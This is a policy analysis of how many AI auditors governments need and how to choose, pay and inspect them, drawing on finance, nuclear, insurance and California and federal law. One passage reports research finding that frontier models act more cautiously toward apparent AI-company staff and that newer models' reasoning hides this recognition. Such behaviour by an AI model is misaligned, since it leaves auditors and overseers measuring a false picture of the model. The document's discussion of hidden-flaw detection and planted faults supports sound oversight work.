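The example assumes that auditors come for a few weeks and leave. If governments want them to stay, how many are needed depends mostly on the number of developers and the size of each resident team.

| Pattern | Residents per company | Residents at six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | 2 | 12 |
| METR's team at Anthropic | 6 | 36 |
| Largest American banks in 2014 | 15–20 | 90–120 |

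The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally kept at least two resident inspectors at a plant. Two can be enough because a reactor changes slowly and specialists from the commission's regional offices visit to inspect particular systems. A frontier developer is more like a large bank, with many products and decisions that change from week to week. Two people could keep officials informed of what was happening there but could check little of it.

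Resident teams could take over the company-wide audits, since they would already know the staff and the records. But a team of 15 is unlikely to include enough biologists, security specialists and machine-learning engineers to test a new model for every danger, so release testers would still be needed. Adding bank-sized resident teams to the 131 release testers gives a total of 221 to 251 people. If residents moved to a new company every three years and needed six months to learn it, the total would be about 20 higher.

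The resident team might also save the testers some time by preparing the records and computer access before they arrive. Nobody has published a figure for how much time this would save. METR's placement at Anthropic, which began only in October, could provide the first evidence if METR recorded how its staff spent their time.

### Scarce skills and pay

Auditors have different skills, which a count of FTEs leaves out. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every kind of specialist who works on the model, because otherwise nobody can audit that specialist's work.

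On this view, an audit has a minimum team size however little work there is. If a developer has 15 kinds of specialist, the audit needs a team that covers all 15 specialties, even if some members have only two days of work. A single pool of auditors could serve several developers more cheaply than a separate team for each, as long as the audits didn't overlap. Chiodo's rule may be too strict, because an auditor can often judge whether an engineer followed a procedure without being able to do the engineer's job. The rule is more convincing for model tests, where an auditor who can't elicit a model's full capabilities will underestimate them.

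The people with the rarest skills also cost the most. In 2024, Stein and colleagues found average salaries of $85,000 to $95,000 for financial accountants, about $122,000 for nuclear cybersecurity analysts, and $150,000 to $182,000 for deep-learning engineers. These are averages across the economy, and frontier developers pay their leading researchers far more. If the average auditor cost $1 million a year instead of $300,000, the 164 auditors in the example would cost $164 million. The $100 million that Obernolte has in mind would then pay for only 100 people.

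Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. He wants to recruit talented people for limited "tours of duty". Some experts who wouldn't accept lower pay for ten years might accept it for two. But if each recruit spent the first six months learning the work, an agency with two-year tours would need a third more people than one with a permanent, experienced staff, or about 218 instead of the 164.

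OpenAI's proposal would let CAISI hire quickly and offer competitive pay, using the special powers that Congress created for its semiconductor programme. Khan thinks this would solve the slow hiring but not close the pay gap. Khan also thinks the institute will almost inevitably recruit from the developers, because few people elsewhere have the necessary experience. Hiring developers' staff would increase the supply of auditors but also the risk of capture.

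Not every post needs a former AI researcher. About half of the nuclear regulator's staff in the first table are technical, and governance audits can use people from accounting or compliance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations lacking some of the necessary skills could subcontract or form consortia. This would help a small organisation cover more subjects, though two consortia that relied on the same virologist could not work at the same time.

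### How much AI tools could do

AI tools could greatly reduce the number of people needed, because they help most with collecting evidence, which the experts estimate makes up about nine-tenths of the work of testing a model. Judging the results and managing the project make up the rest. If tools halved the labour of collecting evidence, the example would need about 72 release testers instead of 131. If they cut it by 90%, it would need 25.

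The larger saving is optimistic because two of the four biggest tasks in the experts' estimates are hard to automate. They depend on specialists working with the model or on watching how ordinary people use it. Software is better suited to tests that run the same way every time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, and to continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as how a model responds to customers' software or whether someone has altered a system's settings.

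Agents have also made some automation unavoidable. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can get the right result after making a huge mistake along the way, so auditors now have to examine every step. An agent may take thousands of steps in one task, and no audit organisation could hire enough people to read them all.

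In the Hugging Face investigation, AI agents read about 1,300 transcripts, which would have taken one person decades, but they missed the falsified records at first. Checking the agents' work can also take a long time. At 100 hours per transcript, one person would need more than three years to read one in twenty of them. Checking only the passages that support the report's main claims would be quicker, but it wouldn't reveal what the agents had overlooked.

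AI investigators are also still unreliable at finding hidden flaws. In the *AuditBench* experiments, the investigator failed more often than it succeeded on most groups of models, even with access to their internal workings. Repeated runs, like additional human auditors, help only if their mistakes differ.

Running more automated tests may not help if the model behaves differently for auditors, because the tests could measure only how it behaves towards them. Researchers at Transluce reported in August that frontier models adapt to who appears to be using them, according to Krywko. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

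Chiodo proposes sampling what the model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both to sample real use and to search for new problems, because each method can catch what the other misses. AI tools can do much of the sampling, but people still have to think of dangers that nobody has encountered yet.

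For now, it seems safer to use AI tools to examine more of what a developer does than to use them to reduce the number of auditors. A team of 164 with good tools could check far more than the example assumes, and it would have enough people to notice when the tools were wrong. Once auditors have measured how often their tools miss planted faults, they can better judge how many people the tools can replace.

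### Why a headcount means little on its own

Two governments could each announce 164 auditors and get very different protection. Suppose the first government's auditors have time to examine everything they are allowed to see, but their limited access means they detect only 20% of the faults, and they report only half of those. The probability that they report a given fault is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The second government's auditors have time to examine only half of the developer's controls, but good access lets them detect 80% of the faults there, and they report all of them. Their probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, four times as high.

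Audits that provide a higher level of assurance also need more people. If an auditor costs $300,000 a year and wages are the only expense, the cost estimates from Brundage and colleagues imply that one basic audit at each of six developers would need 6 to 12 FTEs in total, and that one audit at each at the next level up would need at least 20. The example has 164 auditors, or about 27 per developer, at a cost of about $8 million a year for each developer. It needs more auditors because it includes 20 separate model tests and two company-wide audits at every developer.

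Access can also determine how productive auditors are. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because "they can't get anything done". He argues that auditors mainly need access to the developer's staff. If those staff refuse to explain their records, an audit organisation could hire dozens of people to search files for something an engineer could have told one auditor in an hour.

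Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but their findings have little effect. They seem to have tested Anthropic's most advanced model days before the government forced the company to withdraw it in June, yet their results apparently had little influence on the decision. In the same month, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments. Raising its budget to $100 million would let it test more models, but most of the extra work could be wasted unless officials have to consider the results or the public can read them.

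A government that asks for money to hire auditors should therefore also say which models and records the auditors can examine, who can change or withhold their reports, and what happens when they find a serious fault. It could then start with one or two hundred auditors, record how long each audit takes and how many planted faults they find, and use the results to decide how many more to hire.

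## How many audit organisations there should be, and who should choose and pay them

The 164 auditors in the earlier example could all work for one organisation, or for eight organisations with about 20 people each. They could work the same hours either way, but the number of organisations affects whether anyone can replace a bad one and whether a developer can switch to a more lenient one.

The specialist work of testing one new model takes 60 of the 164 staff, so governments could divide them into only two organisations that can each do the whole job alone. If there were more organisations, they would have to lend each other staff or specialise, as SecureBio does in biology.

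### Too few to punish, or enough to shop among

If a country has only one audit organisation and catches it writing false reports, suspending it would stop all audits. The organisation knows this, so the threat of suspension does little to keep it honest. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that governments have a similar problem with accountants. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000, and governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

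If a country has two audit organisations of equal size, suspending one removes half of its auditors, and with five it removes a fifth. The loss could be temporary if auditors who had done nothing wrong were free to join the remaining organisations.

A single organisation would also use the same methods on every developer, so any danger it overlooked would go unexamined everywhere. Sending different people helps somewhat, as it did in Jin and Lee's study of Florida restaurants. A large organisation could do this by rotating its staff, but they would still have the same training and use the same tests. A second organisation might use different methods, though not if it hired from the same developers and used the same AI tools.

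If there are several audit organisations, a developer can choose the one it expects to be most lenient, which is known as auditor shopping. This can get inadequate safeguards approved even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each organisation would mistakenly approve a developer's inadequate safeguards 10% of the time. If the developer can sound out k organisations before hiring one, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 27% for three organisations and 57% for eight. The chance is lower if the organisations tend to make the same mistakes, but then there is also less to gain from having several.

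Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and mandatory disclosure of financial ties. A public record of every audit organisation a developer had approached would also help, because outsiders could see when the developer had turned away three auditors before hiring a fourth.

### Evidence on competition and leniency

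In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't offer discounts. They can still attract customers by passing cars that should fail, and a grateful customer may bring them thousands of dollars of repair work.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. About 93% of cars passed. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher, which is roughly one more car passing for every hundred that should have failed.

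Other patterns in the data suggest that cheating explains the increase. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more facilities nearby. The effect was clear for cars from model years 1996 to 2000, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and close to zero for newer cars. Facilities in their first year responded about four times as strongly to nearby competitors as established ones did. This is a bad sign for AI auditing, because most commercial auditors would be new and looking for clients.

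The first nearby competitor had the largest effect on pass rates, around three times the average, and the rates kept rising as competitors were added, up to about the sixth. Limiting a market to two or three auditors may therefore not prevent leniency if customers can still choose between them.

Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't prove competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. The effect is also small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that testers fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Drivers can easily travel more than two blocks, so competition from garages further away may explain some of that cheating. The study therefore doesn't show how a true monopoly would behave.

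Credit rating agencies had few competitors but still faced strong pressure to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid agencies to rate how safe the bundles were. Scholl argues that if an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to give the top rating would lose business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market.

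Rating shopping may still be happening. In 2024 the association of American insurance regulators reported that private ratings were on average 2.74 notches, or steps on the scale, higher than public ones. It retracted the paper after a backlash from private capital groups and new rating agencies, according to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*

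In a theoretical model, however, Thanassoulis (2022) shows that markets with many small firms need not be vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by finding a niche. Audit organisations that specialised in different dangers would compete less for the same contracts.

The effect of adding audit organisations depends on who chooses the auditor. If developers choose, each new organisation gives them another chance to find a lenient auditor, but if someone else chooses, it mainly makes the existing organisations easier to replace.

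### Developers choose from a licensed list

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. A regulator whose clients missed the government's targets could lose its licence. Clark works at Anthropic, a company the proposal would cover. The FRONTIER Act would similarly have the largest developers hire licensed organisations, and a pilot in Connecticut allows the state to approve up to five organisations.

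The best argument for this arrangement is that governments understand AI less well than developers do and can't update detailed rules fast enough. Private regulators would work more closely with the technology, and competition would push them to find better and cheaper tests. A developer could also leave an auditor that was slow or incompetent.

The main objection, made in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that developers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them. The threat of losing their licence is supposed to counter this conflict of interest, but it works poorly when disasters are rare. Suppose a good certifier's clients have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a bad certifier's clients have a 2% chance. After ten years, the good certifier has a 90% chance of a clean record and the bad one has an 82% chance, so a government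 that judged them only by results would struggle to tell which licence to revoke.

Judging by results works better for common harms, such as bad financial advice from an AI product. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification organisations, makes a similar distinction. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property, and that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better.

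### A public body assigns the auditors and pays them from a levy

A government could instead charge every frontier developer a levy, put the money in a common fund, and have a public body assign an audit organisation to each developer. The auditors would get a fixed fee whatever they reported. This is close to the system that made auditors more honest in Gujarat, although that experiment also included back-checks.

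The levy could be small. If six developers each spent $10 billion a year on AI research and development, a levy of about 0.08% of that spending would cover the $49 million a year for the 164 auditors in the example. The levy would also help financially weak audit organisations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many audit organisations as relatively small and so at risk of depending on the companies they test.

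Random assignment is harder with AI developers than with factories. Hundreds of plants in Gujarat needed the same few measurements, but an AI audit may need a virologist whom only one organisation employs. If only three organisations were suitable, a developer could also guess which one would be assigned and try to win over all three. The public body could match specialists to tasks by judgement and use a lottery only where several organisations were equally qualified. Each organisation could serve a fixed term of, say, three years, which neither it nor the developer could end or renew. It would then have time to learn how the company works without worrying about the next contract.

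A levy set by law would secure the money for audits, but developers would still control what auditors could see unless the law also guaranteed access. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that an independent body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what it is allowed to see. They want developers to commit money and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either.

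The public body might also misuse its power over the auditors. If it gave the most work to organisations whose reports caused ministers the least trouble, auditors would have a reason to write reports that suited the government. Choosing auditors by lottery or by published criteria would make this favouritism harder.

### The government audits directly

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency for AI like the one that oversees aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Government auditors don't depend on developers for contracts, and the agency that finds a fault can act on it.

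Secrecy is another argument for using government staff for at least some tests. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that some of its findings would be national security secrets. Each additional private organisation with that access would give spies another target. A government agency with a small, security-cleared staff might protect the findings better.

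But a government can't easily replace its own agency, and a single agency's blind spots would affect every audit. The agency would also struggle to match private salaries, and politicians could suppress its findings, as the American administration did with CAISI's.

### An industry body with independent directors

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by them. The industry would provide most of the new body's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Independent members would hold a majority of the seats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would at first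 submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of release in the United States.

Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that the White House has considered a version of the proposal that would put the self-regulating industry body under the SEC. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such a body, though a financial regulator seems an odd choice to oversee tests for biological weapons risks.

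Such a body could pay market salaries and buy enough computing power for large tests, which the government's own institute cannot do. It could also stop developers from undercutting each other on safety, because all of them would have to pass the same tests. A similar proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, by a writer called Mark, would give every member company a board seat, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Mark responds to the worry about capture by arguing that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal public process would be an improvement.

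This doesn't show that an industry body is better than a public one funded by a levy, though it would be a fair comparison if the alternative were no regulation. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the system in which banks paid rating agencies. They also note that although FINRA's public board members outnumber its industry members, people still worry that conflicts of interest could gradually change whom the public members serve.

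FINRA's record is mixed. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* cites research by the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read all of FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013. He found that FINRA had sanctioned only eighteen investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch called investment bankers' self-regulation a failure, though the low number could also mean that bankers behaved well.

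FINRA also spreads its costs over thousands of firms. An AI body might have six main members, and if they paid equally, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income. Compulsory fees would reduce that risk. The developers would also have influence through the tests, which Hassabis expects the body to design in consultation with them at first, before creating its own secret tests later. Nguyen and colleagues would separate these roles. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" means, developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations.

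### Compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI also published in 2026, proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay the resulting claims, so it would want an accurate assessment. It could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them.

Insurers may also have reasons to invest in safety that a single company lacks. In an article for the Institute for Law and AI, Cristian Trout, who now works for an AI insurer, uses fire as an example. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, which doesn't benefit the owner but does benefit an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood. But insurance can also make policyholders less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout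 (2025) collects cases in which insurers did or did not reduce harm overall, and argues that the result depends on the market, including whether companies could otherwise escape paying for harm they can't afford.

An insurer's financial incentive to prevent a disaster depends on the most it would have to pay. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, for an expected harm of $1 billion a year. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. At that limit, the insurer's expected payment is only $500,000 a year. It would have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, and two auditors at $300,000 each would cost $600,000. With a limit of $500 million, its expected payment would be $5 million a year, which could justify about 16 auditors.

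A law could require much larger policies, but insurers may not be able to sell them. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the newspaper that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed. An executive at the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, they can't price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

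Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests that the government ask insurers to estimate the damage from imagined AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism. Insurers would still have to guess how likely such disasters are. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, also from AI Frontiers, proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. Developers with better safety ratings would pay less interest. But someone would have to produce those ratings, which again raises the question of who chooses and pays the assessor.

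It is also unclear whether insurers would examine AI developers closely. Some test a model before selling a policy, which is a kind of audit. But Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that customers resist sharing internal data because they fear insurers will use it to dispute claims. An insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it may face legal claims itself, so it may prefer not to know. Insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

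Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* raises the more basic objection that insurance assumes someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity. Compulsory insurance therefore seems more useful for lawsuits and ordinary accidents, where insurers have money at stake, than as a replacement for audits of the most serious dangers.

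### Paying auditors for catching violations or for preventing them

Whoever pays the auditors also has to decide what to reward. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to show why paying auditors for each violation they catch can fail, even though it seems efficient because an auditor who finds nothing is paid nothing.

In this model, each auditor chooses between high and low quality. A high-quality auditor detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time but ends up 1 unit worse off than a low-quality auditor, who never detects it. AI companies can tell which auditors are high-quality, but the government can't. In the cases that matter most, companies behave safely only if their auditor is high-quality.

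The government has 1.2 units to offer per company. Under what Bova et al. call adversarial incentives, it pays auditors only for catching unsafe companies. Under vigilant incentives, it pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers the auditor missed unsafe behaviour.

| Auditor's choice | What the company does | Net result, adversarial pay | Net result, vigilant pay |
|---|---|---|---|
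| High quality | Behaves safely | −1 | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 |
| Low quality | Behaves unsafely | 0 | 0 |

Adversarial pay rewards auditors for catching unsafe companies. But a good auditor deters companies from being unsafe, so it has nobody to catch. Auditors do better by saving the cost of high-quality audits, and companies then go back to being unsafe. Raising the reward doesn't help, because a good auditor still catches nobody. Vigilant pay rewards good auditors for the deterrence.

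Bova et al. used a computer model in which auditors and companies gradually copy whoever is doing better, and got much the same result. Adversarial pay had almost no effect on safety, while vigilant pay led many auditors, though not all, to choose high quality. Making just 20% of the pay adversarial destabilised the system, but that figure depends on how little the government offers. It offers 1.2, so a good auditor would receive only 80% of that, or 0.96, which doesn't cover the cost of 1. A more generous government could afford to mix the two kinds of pay.

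The model assumes that the government has to find out by itself what auditors missed, so vigilant pay requires good public monitoring. It also assumes that companies can't bribe or capture auditors. The main version has 50 AI companies, and the benefits were weaker with around ten. Reducing the number of auditors to ten made no difference, but the model leaves out competition between auditors for clients, so it can't be used to work out how many audit organisations there should be.

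In the model, private auditors also do better than a government regulator because they overregulate less. With the same detection rate, the government deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down when the risks are too low to justify it. Private auditors give up in some of those cases because they can't earn anything. Bova et al. find that overregulation stops being an important concern when the harm to outsiders is large enough, so this argument for private auditors is weakest for catastrophic risks.

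The Gujarat experiment offers some evidence. Auditors could earn its accuracy bonus whether or not the plant was breaking the rules, so the bonus was closer to vigilant than to adversarial pay. It seemed to help, but the researchers didn't compare it with a reward for each violation.

Paying for accuracy discourages false alarms, whereas under the vigilant scheme auditors lose money only for missing violations and so have a reason to report doubtful ones. For AI, an overseer could base part of the accuracy bonus on planted faults, so that auditors would always have something to find, even at a developer that had done nothing wrong.

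### Comparing the arrangements

For catastrophic risks, having a public body assign auditors has the strongest support, because the Gujarat experiment tested a similar arrangement, while the case for the alternatives rests mostly on argument and analogy. Government staff could handle the secret tests, and compulsory insurance could cover more ordinary harms. Three audit organisations would be a reasonable minimum, since the public body could suspend one and still choose between two. If the 164 auditors in the example were split evenly, each organisation would have about 55 and would occasionally need to borrow people for a full model test.

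| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditors | Who pays | Who can dismiss them | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed market | The developer | The developer | The developer, by switching; the government, by revoking the licence | Leniency wins business |
| Public assignment | A public body | All frontier developers, through a levy | The public body | Few qualified organisations; developers control access unless the law guarantees it |
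| Government audits | The government | Taxpayers | Agency heads and politicians | Low pay, political pressure and one set of blind spots |
| Industry body | The body's board | Mostly the developers | The board, under federal oversight | Developers influence the budget and the tests |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer; the developer can also change insurers | Insurers have little reason to prevent losses above the policy limit |

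## Licensing and checking the auditors themselves

A public body can assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee and still not know whether they did the work. Gujarat's pollution board has had this problem since 2015, because it adopted the new way of appointing auditors without the surprise rechecks. A government that relies on audits of AI developers needs someone to inspect the auditors, the power to punish those who do bad work, and rules for what a developer must do after a critical report.

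### The board that inspects American accountants

American accounting firms used to review each other's work. After Enron collapsed, Congress replaced that arrangement in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation whose members the SEC appoints. A firm must register with the board before it can audit listed companies, and those companies pay most of the board's costs through a compulsory fee.

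The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some of each firm's audits, often risky ones, then read the working papers and question the staff to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for the opinion they signed. They don't usually redo the audit, so they are better at catching an auditor who skipped the work than one whom the client deceived.

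The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticism of a firm's general quality control secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. For violations, it can fine a firm, revoke its registration or bar an individual from auditing listed companies. The power to bar individuals would be especially useful in AI, because suspending one of three audit organisations would remove a third of the auditors.

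Inspections seem to make auditors stricter. The board also inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some countries, including China until 2022, kept its inspectors out. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so these differences may not be due to inspections alone.

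Internal controls are the procedures meant to keep a company's accounts accurate. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that after inspectors criticised audit firms' checks of these controls, the firms became more likely to report failing controls at clients whose accounts turned out to be wrong. This is better evidence that inspections improved the audits than a rise in reported failures across all clients, which could mean only that auditors had become more cautious.

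DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 reforms. These firms were generally worse than those that stayed, and their former clients seem to have got stricter audits from their new auditors. Average quality rose as a result, but AI auditing has no similar surplus of firms to lose.

Firms can weaken inspections if they know which audits the board will choose, a problem that Aobdia and Petacchi have studied. Suppose the board checks one audit in five, but a firm can tell that half of its audits are too routine to attract attention. The chance of a check is then zero for the routine audits and 40% for the rest, so the firm can cut corners on the routine ones without any risk from inspections. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, $50 million, partly because staff had obtained confidential lists of audits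 the board planned to inspect and altered their work on them. Some of the information came through people KPMG had hired from the board.

### What an AI equivalent would have to do

A board inspecting AI audits would start without the detailed standards that accounting inspectors use to check audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that assessing AI systems is an open technical and policy challenge, that there is little agreement on which risks matter most, and that tests often fail to measure what assessors want them to.

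Even so, the board could recheck anything that leaves a record, such as approvals for copying a model. To expose auditors who stop testing early, it could require every auditor to record how many attempts it made, how much computing power it used and which specialists took part. An auditor that stopped after 200 attempts, when others had made 5,000 on a similar model, would have to explain why.

Two honest teams may disagree about what a model can do. The board should therefore punish missing evidence and concealed shortcuts, but treat disagreement only as a reason to look more closely.

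Planted faults avoid this difficulty because the board knows the right answer. Suppose it plants ten, and a careful auditor finds each with probability 0.8 while a careless one finds each with probability 0.3. If the pass mark is six, a careful auditor fails about 3% of the time and a careless one passes about 5% of the time. The board would learn far more this way than by waiting ten years to see whose clients have a disaster. The faults would have to be harmless, such as a forged approval record or a separate copy of a model with a hidden behavior. A few people at the developer would also have to help plant them without telling their colleagues.

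Such checks also need staff. In the earlier example, auditors carry out 120 model tests a year, each taking 12 people four weeks. Repeating one in five would take 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 person-weeks, or about 26 full-time staff on top of the existing 164. These staff would need the same rare skills as the auditors, and ideally wouldn't be hoping for jobs at the organisations they check.

### California's register and voluntary credentials

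California adopted the first American rules for AI auditors on September 9, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. Neither law requires any developer to have an audit.

Starting January 1, 2029, *AB 1405* (2026), as published by CalMatters, requires anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" to be registered with California's Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit of the controls and procedures a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of what a model can do may fall outside it. Auditors submit a description of their services, the standards they use and any certificates they hold. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

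The independence rules are fairly strict about the past but lenient about the future. An auditor may not review its own work or have ties that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though reasonable pay from the auditee doesn't count. The agency might therefore have to decide whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic disqualifies Faculty. An audit organisation also may not assign anyone who worked for the auditee in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

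Nobody may look for a job with a company while taking part in its audit, but an auditor can accept one the day after the audit ends. Legislators dropped a 12-month waiting period that was in an earlier version of the bill, so auditors may still favor a company they hope to work for, which is the same concern critics had about patent examiners.

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting evidence for at least ten years. This would help an inspector recheck an old audit, but the law creates no regular inspections. The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, and can then remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the state's attorney general. For accountants, the state's accountancy board would investigate instead. A developer that got a clean report it didn't deserve has no reason to complain, so exposing misconduct depends mostly on the auditor's own staff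 reporting it.

SB 813 adds a voluntary credential, designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO). Under the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the agency sets criteria for designation, such as technical expertise, protection against conflicts of interest and freedom from the auditee's control, and must write procedures for suspending IVOs. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

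The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The companies know the technology best, but consulting them also gives them influence over what counts as a good audit. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version that would have set up a separate state commission to write minimum standards and more demanding ones.

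These laws affect the chance that a fault leads to a consequence mainly through auditors' honesty and competence. They give auditors no right to see anything. A developer with something to hide can also avoid the system by not hiring an auditor, which reduces that chance to zero however good the registered auditors are.

### What the governor's experts want to add

On September 18, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moves the deadlines forward. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and finish its main work on the register by December 1 of that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also convened experts to consider tougher rules. One would place an IVO inside each frontier company to carry out regular audits, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive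 Order to Rein in AI*.

In recommendations released on November 18, the experts said the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown. The governor's summary calls for "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" but doesn't specify whether auditors would work on site.

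CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the four experts would license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or skill. They also suggest that officials, instead of developers, might assign the audits. One of the four, Gillian Hadfield, co-wrote the proposal for licensed regulators that developers would choose for themselves, so public assignment has support from at least one advocate of private oversight. METR's Rif Saurous had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

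Public assignment and compulsory audits would fix the two biggest weaknesses of the current laws. The experts also recommend a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This recommendation is less well designed because it would widen the price gap between thorough and superficial audits, though a developer would hardly notice an extra 10% on a $1 million bill. A levy on all developers, regardless of their audit spending, would avoid this problem.

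All of this still needs legislation, which California's lawmakers can introduce starting December 7. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23 with two colleagues from each party. It supplies the legal text for one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft the pair had released earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

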